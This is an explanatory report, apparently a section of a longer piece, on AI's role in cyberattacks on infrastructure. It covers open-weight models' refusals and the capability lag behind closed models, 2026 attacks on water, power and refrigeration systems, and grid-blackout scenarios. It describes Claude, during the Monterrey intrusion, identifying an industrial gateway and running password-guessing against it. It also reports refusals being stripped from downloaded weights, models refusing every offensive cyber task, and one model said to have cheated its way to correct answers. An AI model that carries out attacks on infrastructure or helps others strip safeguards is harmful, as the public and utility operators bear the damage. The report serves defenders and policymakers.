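### Why open-weight models weaken these limits

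All of these controls except refusals depend on the company running the model. Once a model's files are public, anyone can run a copy on a private machine, where the maker can't read the traffic, add a classifier or close an account. A hosting company can monitor its own customers, but nobody can force everyone who has a copy to monitor its use. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after launch, but a maker can't do that with a model people have already downloaded.

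Refusals are part of the model, so a downloaded copy still has them, but AISI says that people with the files can often reverse them easily. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while leaving most of its abilities intact.

Some open-weight models, as released, rarely refuse to help with cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), its successor, GLM-5.3, refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. It completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

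Z.ai tried a form of staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the lab held back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Irregular tested the official version and still met no refusals, so the delay seems to have done little to make the model refuse requests.

Open-weight models have advantages for defenders too. A water company can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone else. It can also adapt the model to its equipment, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Open-weight models are cheap, for attackers as well as defenders. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models solved every time.

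### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to find the closed model that an open-weight model matches and count the months between their releases.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Level it reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests of single skills | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, tests of single skills | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
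| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

In July 2026, AISI reported that the lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months, measured in October. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the gap had widened again, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI's own figures differ by nearly three months depending on whether it tests separate skills or whole attacks, and it is less certain of the result for whole attacks because it has fewer such tests.

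AISI had also cautioned that its figures didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 suggested that open-weight models hadn't done so by July. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits for 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The scores include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control of the target on any of the flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

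On average, Kimi K3 also got six steps further than GLM-5.2 through AISI's simulated company network, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The testers ran only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. It was then available only through a hosted service, but TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's files.

GLM-5.3 was released about a month after that test and did better. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own tests, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That would put it only about four months behind on this skill. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in restrictions on open-weight models, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 capable of serious attacks. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security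 fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

A model that matches Mythos Preview may still trail the best closed models of the summer. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 attempts, about 14% of its total, while the best models in the joint test succeeded on nearly half of the flaws, though the two tests may not have counted success in the same way. Recalled code may also have contributed to some of GLM-5.3's results. When Irregular had it look for flaws planted in open-source code, recalled code played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Recall is less help with a company's private software. Irregular has seen closed models use recalled code too, so recall affects the scores more than the comparison between models.

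### How much time the lag gives defenders

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters most when a company restricts its best model. Defenders with access then have several months to look for flaws before criminals can download a similar model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that such restrictions were already futile. That was premature, given how far Kimi K3 trailed closed models a month later, but he was right that restrictions can only delay criminals' access to similar capabilities.

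Four months is often too short to repair a flaw, even one found on the first day. The software's maker may take the usual 90 days to publish a patch, and customers take a median of 43 days to finish fixing a flaw, according to Verizon. Half of the customers would therefore still not have finished after 133 days, or nearly four and a half months. With a seven-month lag, customers would have about four months to install the patch, which is enough for most of them, though some never install it.

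Project Glasswing is an example of such a period. Its partners got access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August. By early November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. GLM-5.3 may not be able to find most of the rest, but each new open-weight model will probably find more.

Some attackers don't have to wait. A few will get past the safeguards on closed models, and a capable state could train its own model. The lag also does little to protect equipment that nobody can patch.

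## Attacks on power, water and other physical systems

Much of the equipment that nobody can patch controls pumps, generators and freezers. In 2026 attackers spoiled food in hundreds of French shops, caused flooding and pressure loss at some American water utilities, and stopped a small British power plant for four days. There is no public evidence that they used AI in any of these attacks. Investigators say attackers did use AI against a Mexican water utility and against industrial controllers in the United States, but have reported no physical damage from either.

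### From the office network to the pumps

Suppose a gang has broken into a water company's office network and wants to cut off a town's water. It first has to reach the OT network. If the company's networks are well designed, the two connect in only a few places, such as a server that passes pump readings to the office, and the gang has to find and get through one of them. It can skip this stage if somebody has connected a controller directly to the internet.

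The gang then has to understand the process well enough to know which output runs which pump. Knowing the equipment isn't enough, because two plants with the same controllers can have quite different layouts.

Next, the gang has to issue a command that causes serious disruption, which many commands would not. Suppose the town uses 250 cubic metres of water an hour and its full reservoir holds 6,000. If the gang stops the pumps that fill the reservoir, the taps keep running for 24 hours. If an alarm sounds when the reservoir is half empty, the staff still have 12 hours to restart the pumps.

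Finally, the gang has to get past safety devices and people. Some safety devices are purely mechanical, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, and no network command can hold it shut. An engineer can also go to the pumping station and start the pumps by hand. Attackers can delay the engineer's response by hiding the problem. CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attackers manipulating the data on control-room screens at American sites. They also changed controllers' rules so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

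AI helps most with the first stage, which takes much the same skills as any other network intrusion. It also helps with parts of the second and third, because a model can explain an equipment manual to someone unfamiliar with waterworks and write programs that communicate with a controller. It is less useful for learning what nobody has written down, such as how operators usually respond to a particular alarm. A model has completed AISI's simulated industrial attack, Cooling Tower, but the harm from a real attack may also be limited by a reservoir that holds a day's water and an engineer who can drive to the site.

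Stolen engineering files could make the second stage easier. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)*, a bulletin for the American water sector, reports that attackers used manufacturers' set-up software to steal project files, which contain the rules a controller follows. A model could probably explain much of such a file to an attacker, although none of the cases below shows anyone using a model this way.

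Simple equipment is far easier to attack. Anyone can predict that setting a freezer to 50°C will spoil the meat inside. This helps to explain why the attacks with the most visible effects were among the simplest.

| Attack | Physical effect | Who was blamed | AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Damaged control equipment, but no loss of power or heat | Russian state hackers | Suspected in one destructive program |
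| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | None found | Nobody | Established |
| American water systems, July 2026 | Flooding, pressure loss and boil-water notices in some places | Iran suspected, without a formal attribution | Unsupported |
| British power plant, July 2026 | One small plant offline for four days | Iran-linked hackers, according to press reports | Unsupported |
| Siemens controllers in the US, reported August 2026 | None reported | Nobody | Established, according to US agencies |
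| French refrigeration, October 2026 | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Unsupported |
| European refrigeration, November 2026 | More spoiled food | Nobody officially | Unsupported |

"Unsupported" means that nobody has published evidence of AI use. It doesn't mean that investigators have ruled it out.

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into Mexican government organisations and the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* puts the number of government organisations at 11. In late February, the security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the attacks. It asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to help analyse the intrusion at the utility.

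Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports findings from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them when they failed, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and turn it into organised Spanish text.

Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords, searching databases and moving between machines. The modules relied on publicly known techniques, so AI mainly sped up the work. For example, a separate system for remotely controlling compromised machines went from basic to professional within two days. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of development to hours.

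The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between OT and office systems. Staff could use the gateway's web page to monitor and control industrial equipment. The attacker hadn't asked Claude to look for industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Claude worked out by itself what the gateway was and judged it an important target because it might lead to the equipment that ran the water and drainage.

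The gateway's web page required only a password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and passwords based on information about the utility, and ran a program to try them. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had got into the OT network.

The attack on the industrial system therefore failed at the first stage, apparently because the utility had chosen a password that wasn't on Claude's lists. Dragos doesn't mention any alarm or employee stopping it. With the right password, the attacker might have been able to control some equipment, but would still have had to work out which commands would do harm. The attacker had come to steal data and might not have wanted to cause damage.

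The gateway was probably not very difficult to recognise, since its manufacturer had published documentation. But Claude pointed it out within hours of the break-in, and a data thief with no industrial knowledge might otherwise have ignored it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* concludes that AI increases the number of attackers who can target industrial systems. That seems right for finding such systems and trying to get in, which is as far as this attacker got.

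Dragos, which sells industrial security products, says that current AI models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that it hasn't seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The company has more to gain from exaggerating the danger than from playing it down, which makes these statements more credible. It also has a commercial interest in advising companies to monitor their industrial networks, although the US government gives the same advice.

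### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and the federal energy and environment agencies warned that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on the Siemens S7 series, a widely used family of PLCs. According to their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers search for S7 controllers that are reachable from the internet and have outdated software or weak protection. They then use AI to write scripts that exploit known flaws, and disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

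The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, settings and rules. They rely on free software that engineers also use to communicate with these controllers, so an attacker doesn't have to work out Siemens' communication method from scratch. The agencies say that AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to make such tools. They give no measurements and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

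The main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings. The agencies think the attackers are probably testing their methods and learning about particular sites so that they can cause disruption later. The agencies list both reading and changing data on controllers among the techniques, but they report no physical damage and name no culprit. The separate July advisory on Iranian-affiliated attackers also covers one of the S7 models. This overlap is weak evidence that the same attackers are responsible, because many groups might want to attack such widely used equipment.

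The list of targeted device models also includes safety controllers, which can stop a process when it becomes dangerous. An attacker who changed the rules on one of these controllers might weaken the last stage of protection, which AI otherwise does little to help attackers overcome. The agencies don't say that anyone has done this. A plant with mechanical safety devices would still have that protection.

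Despite its urgent tone, the warning fits Dragos' account fairly well. In both cases attackers used AI to exploit known weaknesses faster, without inventing a new kind of industrial attack. However, the Siemens scripts work on the controllers themselves, whereas the Monterrey attacker never got past a login page.

### How many American water systems attackers hit

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota, according to the state's IT agency. *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the water supply in one of the towns, Maple Plain, was not interrupted and showed no sign of contamination. Other states soon reported similar attacks, and published accounts gave very different totals.

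The FBI has reported the number of states with incidents, while CISA has reported the number of systems targeted. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a warning issued with the Environmental Protection Agency on 30 July, says that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. On 21 August, CISA said it had seen malicious activity targeting "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*.

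The often-repeated figure of 12 states comes from unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) credits it to CISA, but Food Manufacturing says the government hasn't given a number of states. Twelve may well be right, since the FBI's count of seven was an early minimum. SecureWorld's title is less defensible, because CISA counted systems and one utility can have several. CISA's count is of systems that attackers targeted, and they may not have got into all of them.

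The best-supported summary is therefore more than 100 targeted systems and at least seven affected states, with unofficial reports of at least 12.

The FBI says the attackers reached controllers made by Rockwell Automation over the internet, then changed their passwords and network addresses. The utilities could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. At least one organisation found changes to the controllers' rules at several sites. The damage depended partly on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand.

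Some utilities suffered flooding or a loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. These official accounts are hard to reconcile with SecureWorld's description of the attacks as mostly attempts to explore systems and gain access. SecureWorld also reports CISA's view that there was no significant disruption, which is reasonable for the country as a whole but less so for towns where residents had to boil their water.

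Neither the FBI nor CISA named a culprit in these alerts. American officials think Iranian-linked hackers were probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in CNA's *US cyber defense agency warns hackers are increasingly targeting water systems*. The security company Tenable suspects CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, because it had often attacked small water utilities. The timing also supports Iranian involvement, since the United States and Iran were at war and CISA had updated its warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers and industrial controllers four days before the first attacks.

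Neither alert mentions AI. SecureWorld quotes a security executive who says AI helps attackers find exposed equipment and write exploits, but this is a general comment, not evidence of what happened in July. An experienced group could easily find a controller on the internet and change its password without AI.

CyberAv3ngers appears to have prepared for more serious attacks since 2023, when it put slogans on operators' screens. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group spent 18 months building servers that ran genuine engineering software for several manufacturers' controllers, and learned to change control rules and falsify readings. It still got in through controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, without using a zero-day. If AI can shorten that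 kind of preparation, as the agencies say of the Siemens scripts, groups with less time and money could attempt the same.

### The British power plant

In July 2026, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that Michael Shanks, an energy minister, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but didn't name it. A government spokesperson told LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* that the wider energy system was never at risk.

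Most of the other details come from The Telegraph, which first reported the attack and linked it to Iran. The government hasn't publicly confirmed this link or said how the attackers got in. It isn't clear whether they stopped the generator themselves. The operator might have shut it down as a precaution after an attack on its office computers, just as the wholesaler's lorries stood idle although nobody had tampered with them. Nothing published suggests that the attackers used AI, but too little is known about their method to rule it out.

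Unit 42's research lists the UK energy sector among CyberAv3ngers' targets, which gives the Iranian explanation some support, but ThreatRoundup's summary doesn't connect that finding to this plant. According to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, The Telegraph suggested that the attack may have been a demonstration of what Iranian hackers could do.

A government source told The Telegraph that the plant's capacity was "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's. The plant was also far too small for the law to require its owner to report a cyberattack. The NCSC heard about this attack anyway, but it may not hear about others. The rule makes sense for a single plant, but the NCSC could miss the pattern if somebody attacked many small plants at once.

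### The attack on Poland's energy sites

An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 hit many small sites at once. The attackers targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyber incidents, found that the farms lost their connection to the grid operator but kept producing electricity. Engineers had to repair or replace some of the farms' control equipment, which the attackers had damaged. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data, and the heat supply was not interrupted.

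Investigators agree that Russia was probably responsible but disagree about which hackers did it. CERT Polska linked the attackers' servers to a group that Western governments associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET instead blamed Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence that had attacked Ukraine's power grid before.

CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written part of one destructive program. The attackers used that program against the manufacturing company, so even if the suspicion is right, AI contributed little to the damage at the energy sites. There, the attackers exploited internet-facing equipment that lacked a second login check and controllers that still had default passwords.

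### The refrigeration attacks

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration systems at about 700 French sites. Most were supermarkets, and the others included butchers, food factories and a slaughterhouse. The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours. The supermarket chain Intermarché put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day.

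Some units overheated and caught fire. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* gives the official count of at least 15 fires. In one shop near Bordeaux, the heat set off the sprinklers. The shop's manager thought the attack had begun at about 11pm, but nobody noticed until a delivery driver found the stock room flooded at 4am, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*.

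In November France formally blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that the United States considers the same group as CyberAv3ngers. French investigators cited the servers used in the attacks, similarities with the unit's earlier operations and traces of Farsi. Traces of a language are easy to fake, but the other evidence is harder to dismiss. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft had privately reached the same conclusion. Iran routinely denies carrying out such operations. France also accused the unit of attacking several small hydroelectric plants. MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that those attacks had "moderate effects".

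A second wave in early November hit more than 100 establishments. Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) says it affected at least 11 European countries and its victims included British meat suppliers and French blood service sites. Staff at the blood service sites acted before the heat could damage their stock. The French report doesn't cover this wave, so the official attribution to Iran applies only to the October wave, although the methods were very similar.

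AI played no known part in either wave. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that experts found no evidence of AI use and blamed old software, weak or default passwords, and controllers connected to the internet. Investigators hadn't said whether AI was involved, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. A Belgian official cited AI as a reason to worry about future attacks.

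### Why these attackers didn't need AI

In most of these cases, the attackers avoided the hardest parts of an industrial attack. The controllers were already on the internet, so the attackers didn't have to get from the office network into the OT network. The owners had often left default passwords in place or set none, so no exploit was needed. The attackers also didn't need to understand a complicated process to raise a freezer's temperature or lock an operator out of a pump's controller.

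They also did more damage by repeating one simple attack at many sites than they could have done at any single site. Rival supermarkets often buy refrigeration controllers from the same manufacturer, in this case mainly the Danish company Danfoss. Similarly, the FBI noticed that contractors had set up the networks of several victims of the water attacks in much the same way. An attacker who learns to break into one of these systems can break into the others with little extra work.

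Owners were slow to take the controllers off the internet, even after the French attack. According to Hindustan Times, the security company Forescout found nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems still online in the week before the second wave. Another company, Rapid7, counted nearly 1,000 after it. The companies may have searched differently, so the actual fall may be smaller, but many owners had not acted on three weeks' warning.

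AI could still have helped without leaving a trace, for example by compiling the list of freezers. The cases show only that such attacks are possible without AI. The French government and American officials attribute them to a state-backed group with years of experience, which gives an idea of who can carry them out. AI may matter more by letting less experienced groups do the same, which is the danger the American agencies see in the Siemens scripts.

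AI may also become more useful to attackers as owners take their controllers off the internet, because attackers would then have to go through office networks and find a link to the industrial equipment, as the Monterrey attacker tried to do with Claude. US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in November that Iranian attacks had historically been localised and done minimal damage to poorly protected sites, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). That record is weak evidence of how well-protected sites would fare, because the attackers had so many easier targets.

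### Protections that break the chain

The most effective protection is to take controllers off the public internet. This is simple in principle but can be difficult in practice, because owners don't always know what they have connected. Many of the American water controllers used mobile-phone modems that an equipment supplier or contractor may have installed without recording it. CISA warns that routine security scans can miss these modems, even at utilities with good security. Utilities may therefore have to inspect each site in person to find them.

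Companies also need to separate their office and industrial networks. Where managers only need to see readings, a company can install a one-way link, which lets data out of the OT network but physically can't carry commands back in. Such a link would have prevented anyone, including the utility's own staff, from controlling equipment through the Monterrey gateway. On 28 July the NCSC and its American, Australian and Canadian counterparts published advice on cutting vital systems off from all other networks in an emergency while keeping them running.

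Some staff and contractors need remote access. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, reports CISA's advice to route all of it through one secure gateway, with phishing-resistant logins and monitoring, so that nobody connects directly to a controller. A second login check would also have protected the Monterrey gateway if Claude had guessed the password. This protection works equally well whether or not attackers use AI, because a model that can try thousands of passwords still can't produce an engineer's security key.

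Some controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their rules. The FBI recommends leaving it in the "run" position except during planned updates. A remote attacker can't turn the key, however good their software is. But staff must first check that the existing rules are genuine, or the switch will protect an attacker's changes too. For the same reason, they need a clean copy of the rules stored out of the attacker's reach.

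If all of this fails, manual operation can keep the service going. In July, the effects on each utility depended partly on whether its staff could run the equipment by hand. The FBI advises utilities to practise this regularly, since a plant that has run automatically for ten years may have no staff left who know how to do it. Manual operation also depends on somebody noticing the problem. The French shop with the flooded stock room could have switched off its freezers at 11pm if a thermometer unconnected to the refrigeration system had alerted the manager by phone.

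Manual recovery becomes much harder when attackers hit many sites at once. A technician in Athens took two hours to regain control of one butcher's refrigeration unit. At that rate, restoring 700 sites would take 1,400 hours, excluding travel. A hundred technicians could finish in two working days, but a country may not have a hundred to spare, and frozen food wouldn't last that long at 50°C.

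## What it would take to disrupt a whole country

Technicians can repair 700 refrigeration systems one after another because the phones still work, the vans have fuel and the shops have electricity. In a national emergency many of these things fail together, so technicians must make more repairs with fewer resources.

An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole country has to make the damage spread beyond one site, because countries routinely cope with losing single sites. Grid operators, for example, keep enough capacity in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large power station, and the British plant that went offline in July 2026 was small.

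### How damage spreads

One way to disrupt a whole country is to attack many sites at once, as hackers did in Poland and France. This leaves fewer repair crews and spare parts for each site, but it is also more work for the attacker unless the sites use the same equipment.

Attackers can avoid much of that work by going through a supplier or product that the victims share. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence tampered with an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. The update installed NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their data. It copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions and reached the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk.

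Damage also spreads because services depend on one another. The UK Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* says that a nationwide power failure would disrupt phones, the internet, water, sewage, fuel and gas. Some of these dependencies are circular. Engineers need phones to coordinate grid repairs, and phone masts need electricity. Hospitals have generators, but these need diesel deliveries, and fuel depots need electricity to pump the diesel into tankers. A two-hour power cut is mostly a nuisance, but one that lasts several days becomes an emergency because batteries and fuel tanks run out.

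### What the largest failures have cost

Three recent events give an idea of scale. Nobody has published evidence that AI played a part in any of them.

| Event | What happened | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Destructive malware spread from one tampered update | About $10 billion worldwide, according to US officials |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | A security company sent out a faulty update | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
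| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Ransomware stopped one carmaker | £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion |

The CrowdStrike outage was caused by the company's own update, not an attack. The update crashed customers' Windows computers, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes airlines stopping flights, hospitals cancelling surgery and banks ceasing to process transactions. Allianz Commercial (2026) cites Parametrix's estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, so the worldwide cost must have been higher. The update didn't destroy data, so recovery was much easier than it was for NotPetya's victims.

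Rushing to fix the flaws that AI finds could make accidents like this more common. American officials have linked hurried updates to outages at Microsoft, in US air traffic and on an internal National Security Agency network, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, which summarises a Financial Times analysis.

The most expensive cyber incidents have cost far less than the largest scenarios that researchers consider. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) finds no incident that cost more than $40 billion, and puts the total for all catastrophic incidents since 1998 at about $326 billion. A $100 billion attack would cost at least two and a half times as much as the most expensive so far.

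### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. It was the first cyberattack publicly acknowledged to have caused a power cut. SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, describe how the attack worked in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

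The attackers emailed office staff Word and Excel files that installed malware when the recipient enabled a built-in feature. They stole passwords and used them to log in to the industrial networks through remote-access connections, which apparently had no second login check. They may have spent six months or more inside, learning how the companies ran their systems. Investigators saw no sign that the attackers had used an exploit.

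On the day, the attackers hit all three companies within 30 minutes. They used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at substations. Then they made recovery harder by wiping computers and permanently disabling devices that the control rooms needed to communicate with the substations. They also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls, so customers couldn't report that their power was off.

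SANS and E-ISAC considered the attackers' greatest strength to be their long reconnaissance and closely synchronised attack on several sites, rather than their tools. Even so, the effect on Ukraine's power system was small. SANS reports that staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored all services within three to six hours. It also warns that utilities that rely more on automation may not be able to do the same.

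### A $100 billion attack on the American grid

The attack that researchers have studied most closely is a much larger version of the one on Ukraine's grid. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that causing $100 billion of economic damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. GovAI describes this as about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

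That comparison is easy to check by multiplying the number of people without power by the number of days.

| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 (customers) | 6 hours | About 56,000 |
| US and Canada, 2003 (not an attack) | 50 million | 2 days | 100 million |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million |

GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times as large as the Ukrainian blackout, so "four orders of magnitude" (a factor of about 10,000) is right. The exact ratio is uncertain because some customers got their power back after three hours, which would make it larger, and a customer is often a household of several people, which would make it smaller. With reasonable adjustments, the ratio is between 5,000 and 25,000.

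The cost estimate of about $143 per person per day also looks reasonable. *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures* (2022) puts the cost of the 2003 blackout at about $6 billion, or $60 per person per day, which is a little over $100 at today's prices. A week without power would probably cost more per day than two days, because food spoils and backup fuel runs out.

GovAI considers two ways of causing such a blackout. One is to physically damage critical equipment. The largest transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission, can take years to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that attackers could damage them by hacking thermostats to switch on and off every few minutes, or by using flaws in control software to suddenly shift the load. With either method, attackers would have to defeat the protective devices that disconnect a transformer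 in danger.

The other way is to start a cascading blackout and then keep the power off. When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines. If that overloads them, protective devices disconnect them too, and the load moves again. A local fault can black out a region within minutes. But the disconnections also protect the equipment from damage, so operators can usually restart the grid within a day or two. To keep the power off for a week, attackers would have to disrupt the restart repeatedly while the operators were looking for them.

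A cascade spreads by itself but doesn't last. Damaging transformers has a longer effect because they stay broken, but an attacker would have to damage a lot of them to disrupt a whole country.

GovAI found that the main obstacle to a blackout on this scale is attackers' limited capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than the lack of any single narrow technical skill. This fits the Ukrainian case, where coordination was already the hard part of attacking three companies. No single test of an AI model, such as whether it can write an exploit for a controller, would therefore show that the attack had become possible.

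Some experts think far fewer targets would be enough. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, mentions a scenario in which disrupting nine transformers causes widespread outages. The two claims are compatible, because widespread outages don't have to last a week. Attackers would also need to know which nine to choose, and the right nine may change as operators reroute power.

### Getting 50 sites to fail together

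A hypothetical example shows why coordination is so difficult. Suppose an attack works only if 50 sites fail on the same day, and each attempt to gain control of a site has a 30% chance of success. The attackers would have to attempt about 167 sites to gain control of 50 on average (50 ÷ 0.3), and nearly 200 to be 90% sure of getting at least 50.

The attackers also have to go unnoticed. If one company finds the intruders and warns the others, defenders across the country will start looking for the same signs. The table shows the chance that nobody notices any of the attempts, if each has an independent 1% or 5% chance of being noticed.

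| Success rate per site | Attempts needed | Unnoticed, if the risk is 1% each | Unnoticed, if the risk is 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 167 | 19% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 84 | 43% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 56 | 57% | 6% |

Stealth matters more than skill in this example. Attackers who succeed 30% of the time with a 1% risk of discovery do better than those who succeed 90% of the time with a 5% risk. The risk also continues after a break-in, because attackers must stay hidden at the first site until they are ready at the fiftieth. In the meantime, somebody may change a password or replace a server and shut them out without knowing they were there.

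AI agents could greatly change some of these numbers, most clearly the amount of human work. Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* says the attackers spent six months learning how the operators worked. At six months per site, one team would need about 84 years to cover 167 sites. If agents did most of the work and the team spent only two weeks on each site, the total would fall to about six and a half years, so seven teams could finish within a year. A medium-sized state could probably find seven such teams, but few organisations could assemble the 84 needed to finish in a year without agents.

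Agents could also raise the success rate, since the best models can now build their own exploits. Their effect on the risk of discovery is less clear. Agents repeatedly attacked decoy systems in the Fudan University test, and an agent that makes the same mistake at 167 companies gives defenders 167 chances to notice it. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but defenders will also use AI to monitor their networks.

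AI has much less influence over how many sites must fail, because that depends on how engineers built the grid. A model might help attackers choose better targets so that they need only 40 sites, but it can't make a grid collapse if the remaining power stations can carry the load.

The calculation also treats each site separately. If sites share a controller, as many of the French shops did, a single flaw may let attackers into all of them, though a patch could then shut them out everywhere at once. The freezer case is also weak evidence about power stations. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* points out that being able to take over one type of internet-connected controller doesn't mean attackers could easily take over a grid.

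### Why GovAI prefers a lower threshold

Some AI companies promise to add safeguards when their models reach a certain level of ability. GovAI thinks the ability to enable a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards against such an attack.

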